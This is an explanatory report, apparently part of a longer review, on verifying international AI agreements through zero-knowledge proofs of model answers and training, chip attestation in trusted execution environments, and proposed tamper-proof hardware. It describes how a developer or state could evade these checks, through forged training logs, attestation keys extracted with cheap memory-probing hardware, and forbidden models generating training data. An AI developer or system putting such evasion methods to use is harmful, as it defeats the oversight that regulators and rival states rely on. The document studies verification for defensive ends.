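*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives timings for two earlier systems, both from 2024, that show how quickly the field has moved. ZKML needed 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a version of GPT-2, and zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU for LLaMA-2-13B.

| System | What the researchers proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
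|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 seconds, 128 virtual processors | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds, one A100 | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | 94 seconds, one processor | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | 58.8 seconds, one H100 | Yes |

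The times aren't directly comparable because the hardware, text lengths and statements proved differ. Solberg tried to adjust for some of these differences and found that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token.

Methods with weaker guarantees can take even less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method then available, on a single pass through a model with 7 billion weights. In *Maverick*'s method, the server only runs the model, and the user's computer does the checking.

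### Why ordinary answers don't match the proofs

Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has no odd numbers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually keep more digits than this while adding, but the order can still change the result slightly.

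The order of the additions varies with the software and with how many other users' requests the GPU is processing at the same time. The resulting difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks. The model then generates every later word from a different text.

FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving statements about an integer version of the model instead of the 16-bit version people normally use. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit model in its most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's differed at 13.7% of positions.

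Small disagreements add up over a whole reply. If each token had a 6.8% chance of differing, independently of the others, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932^100, or less than one in a thousand. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. The researchers compared the tokens without making full proofs, but the result means an honest company running its usual software would fail a strict check.

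A company could solve this by giving users the integer model's answers, as Solberg envisions. The loss of quality may be tolerable. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the company would have to replace the software it has tuned for speed, and an agreement would have to require every provider to do the same.

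FlashProve also has a more lenient option that accepts tokens the integer model ranks below its first choice. Ticong points out that passing this test doesn't establish how the provider generated the text. If the limits are loose enough, another model's answer might also pass.

### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next is meant to prove answers from an ordinary floating-point service without changing how the service runs the model. Despite its name, it is not Anthropic's successor to FlashProve. Liang Song, an independent researcher who isn't among FlashProve's authors, wrote the paper alone.

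While the model answers a request, added code records the numbers that pass between operations. Afterwards, a background program commits to this record and proves a random sample of the operations. For each one, it recalculates the result from the recorded inputs inside the proof and tests whether the recorded output matches to within that operation's rounding error. Differences don't accumulate, because every check starts from numbers the service actually used. In trials on five models, this test wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of work.

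The sampling weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose these settings to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a request to a smaller model. Lowering this limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

Song's full results are for small models. For Qwen3-0.6B (about 600 million weights), one version needed 450 seconds of GPU time to make an 8 MiB proof, which took about 11 seconds to check. The whole process took about 103 times as long as answering the request, and Song suggests proving no more than 1% of answers. A test on a model with 30 billion weights covered only one component, exposed some of the weights, and did not connect the computation to the answer the user received. Song also lists a complete zero-knowledge argument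 for the fastest version as unfinished work. The method is a plausible way around the floating-point problem, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a large secret model.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Anthropic thinks proofs like these could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They would work best for checking that a model has not changed. Suppose a government institute tests a model in March and records the model's commitment. In June, the institute could check a user's answer against that commitment to see whether the company was still serving the tested model. A regulator could use the same method to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

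The institute has to know which model the commitment belongs to. Ticong warns that a customer who gets the commitment only from the company under suspicion has no independent way to identify the model. The commitment also reveals nothing about the model's training, so a state could train a model above the agreed threshold, commit to it and then truthfully prove that it produced each answer. Detecting that would take a separate proof of how the state trained the model.

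FlashProve protects developers better than it protects users. Checking one of its proofs requires both the question and the answer. This is fine when the user checks the proof, but a foreign inspector would have to read someone else's conversation. NanoZK can give an auditor a cryptographic commitment to the prompt instead of the prompt. However, the auditor still sees the answer, which can reveal most of the question, as a reply about the safety of sertraline in pregnancy would.

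Proofs of answers are much weaker evidence about how a company uses its computing power, although Infobae reports that Anthropic also sees a use for them in checking commitments about how companies allocate it. Song explains that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of a computation, but not which GPU did what. A company with 10,000 chips could give valid proofs for a million answers while half of its chips trained a forbidden model. The size of the committed model is also an unreliable guide to the work behind an answer, because Gong, Liu and Li showed in 2026 that a "hollow" model can appear large while needing very little computation.

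Making the proofs would itself complicate compute accounting. The service in the earlier example would declare that it used about 10,800 H100s to prove its answers. If its engineers secretly doubled the speed of the proving software, about 5,400 of those chips would be free for other work, and the verifier would receive the same proofs.

An agreement that limits training would therefore need some other way to record everything the chips do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates collecting the evidence from examining it. Network taps would normally collect the records, and the prover would commit to them before anyone chose which ones to check. The "tentative plan A" is to examine the chosen records on computers with no outside connection. Plan B is to use zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to become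 the better choice. They would replace only the isolated computers, so the taps would still be needed.

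## Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained

An agreement that limits training needs evidence of how a model got its weights, which a proof about its answers can't provide. That evidence is harder to produce because every training step changes the weights, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. When a model answers questions, its weights stay fixed, so one commitment to them can cover millions of requests. Each training step runs the model forwards on a batch of data, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. The developer usually wants to keep the training data secret too.

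A model with a single weight shows what there is to check. Suppose the weight is *w* = 2, the model predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*, and the training example is *x* = 3, *y* = 9. The model predicts 6, which is 3 too low. Training measures the error by its square, (*wx* − *y*)², and the slope of that with respect to *w* is

2*x*(*wx* − *y*) = 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−18) = 2.9, and the model now predicts 8.7. Each step of a frontier training run does the same kind of calculation for billions of weights and millions of tokens.

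### Repeating parts of the run

The simplest check is to repeat some of the training steps, as in Shavit's protocol. Two years earlier, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposed that developers keep a similar log of each run, including copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints. In the example, the verifier would start from a weight of 2, train on (3, 9) and expect 2.9, allowing for hardware noise.

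Jia and colleagues were thinking mainly of disputes over stolen models and of companies that pay others to train for them. A thief has the final weights but not the log, and they argued that working backwards from the weights to a convincing log takes at least as much computing as training. They also assumed an honest, trusted verifier, because the verifier needs both the weights and the data to repeat any of the training. This may be acceptable when a court is deciding who owns a model, but under the imagined agreement, an American company would have to give China its model to prove that it had trained the model legally. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, notes that developers may hesitate to reveal these logs even for ordinary commercial reasons.

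Other researchers soon found ways to forge them without working backwards. A forger can falsely claim that the starting weights were random when they were already close to the final ones. A forger can also invent data that moves the weights to whatever values the forger wants. Suppose a developer secretly trained the one-weight model on forbidden data and ended at *w* = 5. The developer could claim to have started at 2 and used the example *x* = 3, *y* = 16. The slope is then 2 × 3 × (6 − 16) = −60, and the new weight is 2 + 3 = 5. A verifier who repeats this step will get exactly 5, although the developer never trained on that example. In real models, attackers can get a similar effect by adding carefully chosen noise to genuine data.

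A forgery that costs as much as training is of little use to a model thief, who wants to save money, but a state hiding a forbidden training run may gladly pay that much. Shavit therefore used the log to check whether a developer had followed the rules on training, with a trusted cluster doing the repeats. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to show which data produced a model, even if the cheater can use any feasible amount of computing. The developer would have to commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. This leaves a forger much less freedom to choose convenient starting weights, or to pick each example to suit the current weights.

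The other main tool takes little enough compute to use on every stretch of the log. Language models are better at predicting text they have just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models, the advantage was largest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text. The verifier can use this to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier measures how much the model's predictions improved between two checkpoints on passages it never trained on, and finds the threshold that the least-improved 10% fall below. If 4% of the passages in the claimed data fall below that threshold, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed passages, because skipped passages should fall below it as often as those the model never trained on.

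Choi and colleagues propose checks that can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for a training run. But they call the methods heuristic, and they expect an efficient check to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items. This is a problem if the rule concerns a small collection of dangerous documents. Their verifier also sees the weights and data, and they leave confidentiality to future work.

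Recent schemes commit to more of the run before anyone chooses what to check. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimizer's state (values that the training software updates and carries from step to step). In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist publishes a hash covering all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments another scientist will repeat, so the first scientist can keep the checkpoints for those segments and delete the rest. These commitments make it harder to rewrite a log later. But whoever repeats the segments still needs the weights and data, so rivals would have to do the repeats in a sealed facility or replace them with proofs.

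### Proving each step without showing it

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. In the one-weight example, the prover would commit to the starting weight 2, the training example (3, 9) and the updated weight 2.9, then prove that these hidden numbers satisfy the equations for the prediction, the slope and the update. The verifier would learn that the step was correct without seeing any of the numbers. For a language model, the prover can use the same sumcheck and table-lookup methods as for proving a model's answers, but the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update.

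The prover can combine the proofs for each training step into one, rather than leave the verifier with hundreds of thousands of files. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that a valid proof of step 1 exists. The proof for step 3 shows that step 3 was correct and that a valid proof of step 2 exists, and so on. The final proof is short and covers the whole run, so the verifier doesn't need the earlier ones.

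Garg and colleagues gave the first practical protocols for proving training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs across the layers and training steps of neural networks and was aimed at networks with millions of weights. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proved each step of training for a deep network. It folds these step proofs into one, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single step for a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with about 10 million weights.

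*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest so far to a proof of language-model training. It proves fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, while hiding the weights and data. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one training step on one piece of text took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an A100, a data-centre chip older than the H100. The proof for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fitted on a single chip only because the software processed the layers one at a time. The system outputs a set of proofs for the steps and doesn't fold them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to fold its proofs and to prove a step in 17 to 31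 seconds, but those timings mean little because the paper apparently doesn't give the model's size.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent system with "proof of training" in its name, proves how well a finished large language model scores on a test rather than proving any of its training. The paper considers it impractical to prove every backward pass of such a model. The developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to the test.

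| System | What the researchers proved | Model size | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Training of a logistic regression | About 1,000 weights | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for commitments | 350 MB |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments | 1.63 MB |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step for a small add-on | 3 to 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | Commitments of 136 to 233 MB |
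| Liang and colleagues | A score on 512 tokens, with no training step | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 for commitments | 17 to 20 MiB |

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, regardless of how long the model trained. They got this estimate by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, and did not prove a real model from end to end.

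Such a score could still be useful. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's average prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A regulator worried about biological weapons could choose texts on virology and check whether a secret model predicts them suspiciously well. The regulator would need new texts for each test, because the developer sees the old ones. The regulator couldn't learn from the score what data the model had trained on or how much computing went into it.

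### How far away a frontier run is

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give the latest figures for how long it takes to prove a training step. They ran Liao and colleagues' software on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving a step took 5,000 times as long as performing it when the text had 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long when it had 2,048. The original paper on the software, which Wang co-wrote, puts the overhead at about 1,000 times.

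The highest figure, 11,100, is doubtful. The proof took 253 seconds, so this figure implies that an ordinary training step took about 23 milliseconds. A fine-tuning step of this kind needs roughly four operations per weight per token, a total of about 5.7 × 10^13. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so the step should have taken at least 0.18 seconds. The ordinary step used for comparison therefore probably covered only part of the model. If the proof covered the whole model, the true overhead is no more than about 1,400, but 11,100 may be right if the proof covered the same part. A range of 1,000 to 11,100 allows for both cases.

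For a 100-day training run, the proof would take between 100,000 and 1.11 million days on the same chips, or about 270 to 3,000 years. A developer who trained a model at the hypothetical threshold of 10^25 operations on 1,160 H100s would need between 1.2 million and 13 million H100s to finish the proof in another 100 days.

This estimate assumes that the overhead stays the same for bigger models, newer chips and full training, that folding the proofs takes no extra computation, and that the prover can work on many steps at once. The last assumption is reasonable, because after the run the prover has the weights from before and after every step (or can recompute them). In full training, unlike fine-tuning, the prover would also have to commit to all the weights again after each step. This extra work would be small compared with the rest of the proof, because a frontier training step covers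 millions of tokens.

Better software could close much of the gap. Proving inference with Anthropic's FlashProve takes about 72 times as long as running it normally. If proofs of training became equally efficient, proving a 100-day run would take about 20 years on the same chips, or 100 days on 72 times as many.

Another obstacle besides speed is the mismatch between integer proofs and floating-point models. It is worse for training because rounding differences would build up over the run and produce different weights, so a proof about the integer version wouldn't apply to the developer's model. Developers would have to train in integers from the start, and Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether models trained this way would be as accurate.

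They suggest committing to every step during the run and later proving only a random sample, which would take less computing than proving every step. Proving one step in 10,000 would take roughly 0.1 to 1.1 times as much computing as the run itself, but would probably miss a violation confined to a few hundred steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) already describes a system that records fine-tuning in blocks that can be recomputed later, although it relies on trusted hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. According to Xia and colleagues, the recording added 11–36% overhead to training and took up 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 samples on a model with 14 billion weights. At that rate, a billion samples would fill at least 87 million GB, so a large run would have to delete most of its records along the way.

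### What a regulator could learn

If proofs of training became practical, a regulator could check compliance with several kinds of rules without seeing the model. Suppose a law bans training on 10,000 listed papers about enhancing viruses. The developer could prove that none of them is in the committed dataset and that every training step used only that dataset. The proof would also have to show that the run started from random weights. Otherwise the developer could train on the banned papers first and start the official run from the resulting model, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* warns about in a similar setting. A check against the exact texts would still miss reworded copies of the papers.

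The proof could also establish how many operations the run used, as a compute threshold requires, because that number follows from the model's design, the amount of data and the number of steps. A developer could likewise prove that it had carried out a required step. Xia and colleagues describe VeriDP, a system that proves that training limited the influence of each person's data and added the promised amount of random noise. The largest model it has handled has 11.2 million weights. A similar proof might one day show that a developer had given its model the required safety training. To check that nobody retrained the model afterwards, the regulator could compare the commitment at the end of training with the one in the proofs of the model's answers.

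Like proofs of answers, proofs of training can't rule out other training by the developer, because they cover only what Xia and colleagues call "a precisely specified computation". The developer could even use a forbidden model trained on other chips to generate the permitted model's training data, and the proof would still correctly show that the permitted run used only its committed dataset.

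## Chips that report on their own work, and whether rivals can trust them

Cryptographic proofs take tens to thousands of times as much computing as the work they prove. A chip can instead sign a statement, called an attestation, about the work it is doing. Signing takes a fraction of a second, however large the model is. An attestation is convincing only if the chip's owner can't interfere, so the work runs inside a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cloud companies already rent out machines with these features as "confidential computing".

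A TEE can also protect several parties from one another. Suppose a hospital wants a developer's secret model to summarise patients' notes on a cloud company's servers. The hospital doesn't want the developer or the cloud company to read the notes, and the developer doesn't want anyone to copy the weights. The hospital can send its encrypted notes, and the developer its encrypted weights, to the same TEE, which decrypts them and runs only the program they have agreed on. The hospital gets its summaries, and the cloud company sees only encrypted traffic.

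Under an AI agreement, a foreign inspector could use the same arrangement to test a secret model. The developer couldn't read the questions and prepare for them, and the program could release only a pass or a fail. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations of this general kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

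### One attestation from start to finish

The developer has to know what software is running on the cloud company's server before sending its weights there. The server starts with secure boot, in which a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the next. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this process on NVIDIA's H100. A dedicated security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that manages the rest of the GPU before letting it start.

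Next, the server's main processor measures the agreed program by hashing it as it loads. If an engineer at the cloud company has added a line that copies the patients' notes to a disk, the hash will be different.

The developer keeps the decryption key for its weights on a server called a key broker. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once. Without the challenge, the cloud company could record a good report and replay it later from a machine running other software.

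The main processor then signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement and a new public key whose matching private key never leaves the TEE. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from secrets that NVIDIA builds into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that the broker makes. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the approved program, and the challenge must be the one the broker has just sent. If all three checks pass, the broker encrypts the weights' decryption key with the new public key, so that only the TEE can open it, and sends it. The hospital can make the same checks before it sends the notes.

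The measurement normally covers only the software's initial state. If the program loads a model later, the measurement won't identify it, so the program has to hash the model too and include that hash in a later report. Bicakci stresses that attestation can show which model processed which input, but not whether the model made a good decision.

The hospital and the developer no longer have to trust the cloud company, but they must trust the chipmakers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists what one such system relies on: Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, NVIDIA's reports on its GPUs, and an Intel service that checks the main processor's reports. It leaves out of scope any side channels, such as timing, beyond those the vendors have documented. This is probably a good trade-off for a hospital, but a Chinese verifier would have to trust two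 American companies.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100 generation. Because the GPU's data and instructions arrive through the server's main processor, that processor needs its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The two chips agree on secret keys and encrypt what passes between them. Data in the H100's memory is unencrypted, and the design relies on the difficulty of probing memory that sits in the same package as the GPU.

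Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, had to piece it together from patents, talks and intercepted messages. They couldn't establish for certain which of two processors in the GPU produces the attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents.

The protection's effect on speed is easier to measure. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares speed with the protection on and off on one machine with eight B200s, the generation after the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes the same comparison on rented H100 machines, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports an earlier H100 measurement.

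| Measured by | Hardware and work | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, inference | Under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, inference on two models | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, inference with tuned software | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

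The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at its usual speed, and nearly all of the slowdown comes from encrypted communication. Sending the GPU a piece of work from the main processor takes about 15.7 millionths of a second instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent work to the GPU about 181 times in each step, and the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the whole step into one handover, the slowdown fell to 4%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the H200, where the slowdown is large for short inputs and small batches and shrinks as they grow.

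Training loses more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. A 100-day run would take roughly 110 to 115 days.

The lowest figures deserve some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and their results depend on patches and settings that many operators won't have. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, ran their tests with Secure Boot, part of the usual protection, disabled. But even the worst result in the table, a 17.5% loss, is far less overhead than a cryptographic proof adds. A service that now needs 150 H100s would need about 182 at that loss, and about 10,800 if it proved every answer with FlashProve.

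### A certificate that reveals only the kind of work

Cloud customers use attestation to identify the software on a machine. An agreement would need something closer to a record of the machine's work, which Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate. A certificate for one hour of one chip's time could be as short as "This chip did nothing except inference of approved models."

To justify that sentence, trusted software on the chip would have to hold a list of the approved models' hashes and hash each set of weights as it loaded. It would run only programs that read the weights without changing them, and it would hash the weights again at the end of the hour to confirm they hadn't changed. Then it would sign the sentence together with the chip's number, the hour and the verifier's latest challenge. The verifier wouldn't learn which of the approved models had run, what users had asked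 or how long the answers were. An idle chip would issue the same certificate as a busy one, so the verifier wouldn't learn how much business the prover was doing either.

Bicakci has designed a more detailed record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. It contains hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules, along with the signed result. An appeals board could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the agency used the declared model. The design has not been built. Its record also discloses more than the one-sentence certificate, because anyone with two records can tell whether the same model produced both.

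A prover with something to hide could delete a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot permanent, so that the chip can run only software that always issues certificates. If the software numbered the certificates, a gap in the numbers would show that one was missing.

Recognising the work is harder, because an AI laboratory writes new code every day instead of running a few approved programs. The trusted software would have to find the weights and training data in unfamiliar code whose author may have disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A developer can also break the rules while the chip's certificate remains accurate. If it runs an approved model to write training data for a forbidden one, the chip has only done inference.

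### What companies and researchers have built so far

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own servers. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes an attestation much like the hospital's, and the developer can withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

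The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. It runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but not the GPU's cryptography. The manifest also controls only where a model can run. An inspector could use it to confirm that a developer had unlocked its weights on registered machines, but not to find out what else those machines did.

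Lucid Computing's software comes closer to a workload certificate. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, it runs inside the TEEs of AI chips, checks whether a particular model is running or whether the chip is being used for training, and reports only yes or no. Kristian Rönn, Lucid's chief executive, says the design protects trade secrets and users' privacy. The article doesn't describe any test of the software against a prover trying to fool it. The software depends on existing TEEs, so it can't be more trustworthy than they are.

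Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would replace much of that hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor. The processors in a data centre could add up the work done on thousands of chips and sign a statement that a model had used less than 10^25 operations, without giving the actual number. If anyone tried to open a case, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

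A FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. It could block large training jobs that lacked a licence, or stop the AI chip from working unless the guarantee processor installed an update every three months. The power to set these rules might belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states voting together. A state that wanted only reports could leave enforcement out.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take four more years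 for enough of the new chips to come into use. Nobody has published how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

Ansari compares two alternatives for counting operations. The first is to scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would not share a single protective case. The second is to use counters that the H100 already has. This would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because firmware can access the counters, which engineers designed for debugging.

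### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. All three used hardware that an attacker attaches to the server's memory.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says the equipment for the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks costs between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says it costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

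| Attack | What the researchers broke | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel's SGX | Up to about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV | Less than €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's GPU protection | Less than $1,000 |

TEE.fail weakens the case for attested hardware the most, because it attacks TDX and SEV-SNP, the TEEs that NVIDIA's system depends on. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such a key, a prover can run any software outside a TEE and sign a report that everything is in order. A stolen key also endangers the developer, because the key broker in the hospital example would accept a false report and send the weights' decryption key to an ordinary computer. Pogorelec points out that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether it was made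 with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware.

Chipmakers say they never promised to stop these physical attacks. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks fall outside the protection it described in 2021, although an optional setting on its newer processors helps against Battering RAM. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail. But in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that someone with physical access is exactly the attacker these systems are supposed to defeat.

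Both positions are reasonable for a cloud customer, because the attacker would usually be a rogue technician, whom the cloud company has its own reasons to catch. When an agreement is being verified, the likely attacker is the prover, who owns the building, employs the technicians and has years to work. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the prover already has. A verifier that kept a register of keys would notice if many servers signed with the same stolen key, so the prover might have to attack each server separately. The 1,160 H100s in the hypothetical training run would fill 145 eight-GPU servers. If each attack took only the three minutes that Schneier mentions, one person could finish in just over seven hours.

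Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and related security features from Intel and AMD. They also note that some products have become more secure, such as the iPhone, whose secure boot hobbyists used to defeat regularly. But flaws in a chip's circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly one year's shipments of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

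### Whose chip, and in whose building

Even with a better TEE, rivals would still have to decide whether to trust the chip's maker. If an American company runs NVIDIA chips in Texas, China has to trust a report from an American chip in a building that Americans control. If a Chinese company runs the same chips in Shanghai, the United States can trust the supplier more, but the Chinese operator has physical access to the hardware. If the chips in Shanghai come from Huawei, the United States has to trust a report from a Chinese chip in a building that a Chinese company controls.

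The supplier could cheat without changing the chip's design. A company that holds the master signing key can issue a valid identity for a chip that doesn't exist, and its government might order it to. The supplier could also alter a chip during manufacture. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one author's working draft, describes an experiment in which researchers changed a chip's behaviour by altering its dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. They did not add circuits or alter the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

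Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar problem. An inspector needs an instrument to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The host fears that the instrument secretly records the design, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. According to the same working draft, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An H100, by contrast, has 80 billion transistors. The draft also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect a solution within a few years, though it doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble.

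Free Times reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. FlexHEGs could do both, since Petrie and colleagues' list of possible uses includes location checks and expiring licences. Requiring several states to approve each new rule might make FlexHEGs more acceptable, but it wouldn't protect against a hidden off switch, which would worry a suspicious buyer most.

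### What could make a shared chip acceptable

Guards would be the most effective defense against the attacks of 2025, because someone has to enter the server room and attach the equipment. Intel advises anyone relying on its attestations to find out how well the machines are physically protected, and it gives owners a way to prove which machines they control. The *System overview* draft proposes that each side use its own hardware instead of sharing a chip, but it still requires cameras, sensors or vetted guards.

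However, the guards would have to be in place before the prover had a chance to tamper with the chips. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, so a prover could extract the keys before the guards arrived and use them for as long as they remained valid. Guards would have to watch new chips from the factory onwards, and chips already in service would need new keys or replacement. Foreign guards would also raise some of the same objections as foreign inspectors, though a guard at the door of a server room sees less than someone reading the logs.

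Guards can't protect against a hidden change made before a chip leaves the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design of the guarantee processor and letting every party monitor its manufacture. Each state could then scan a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. This is more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for a GPU, whose designers must put speed first and whose maker wants to keep its circuits secret. But Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem, and altered dopants could escape a scan that checks only the layout.

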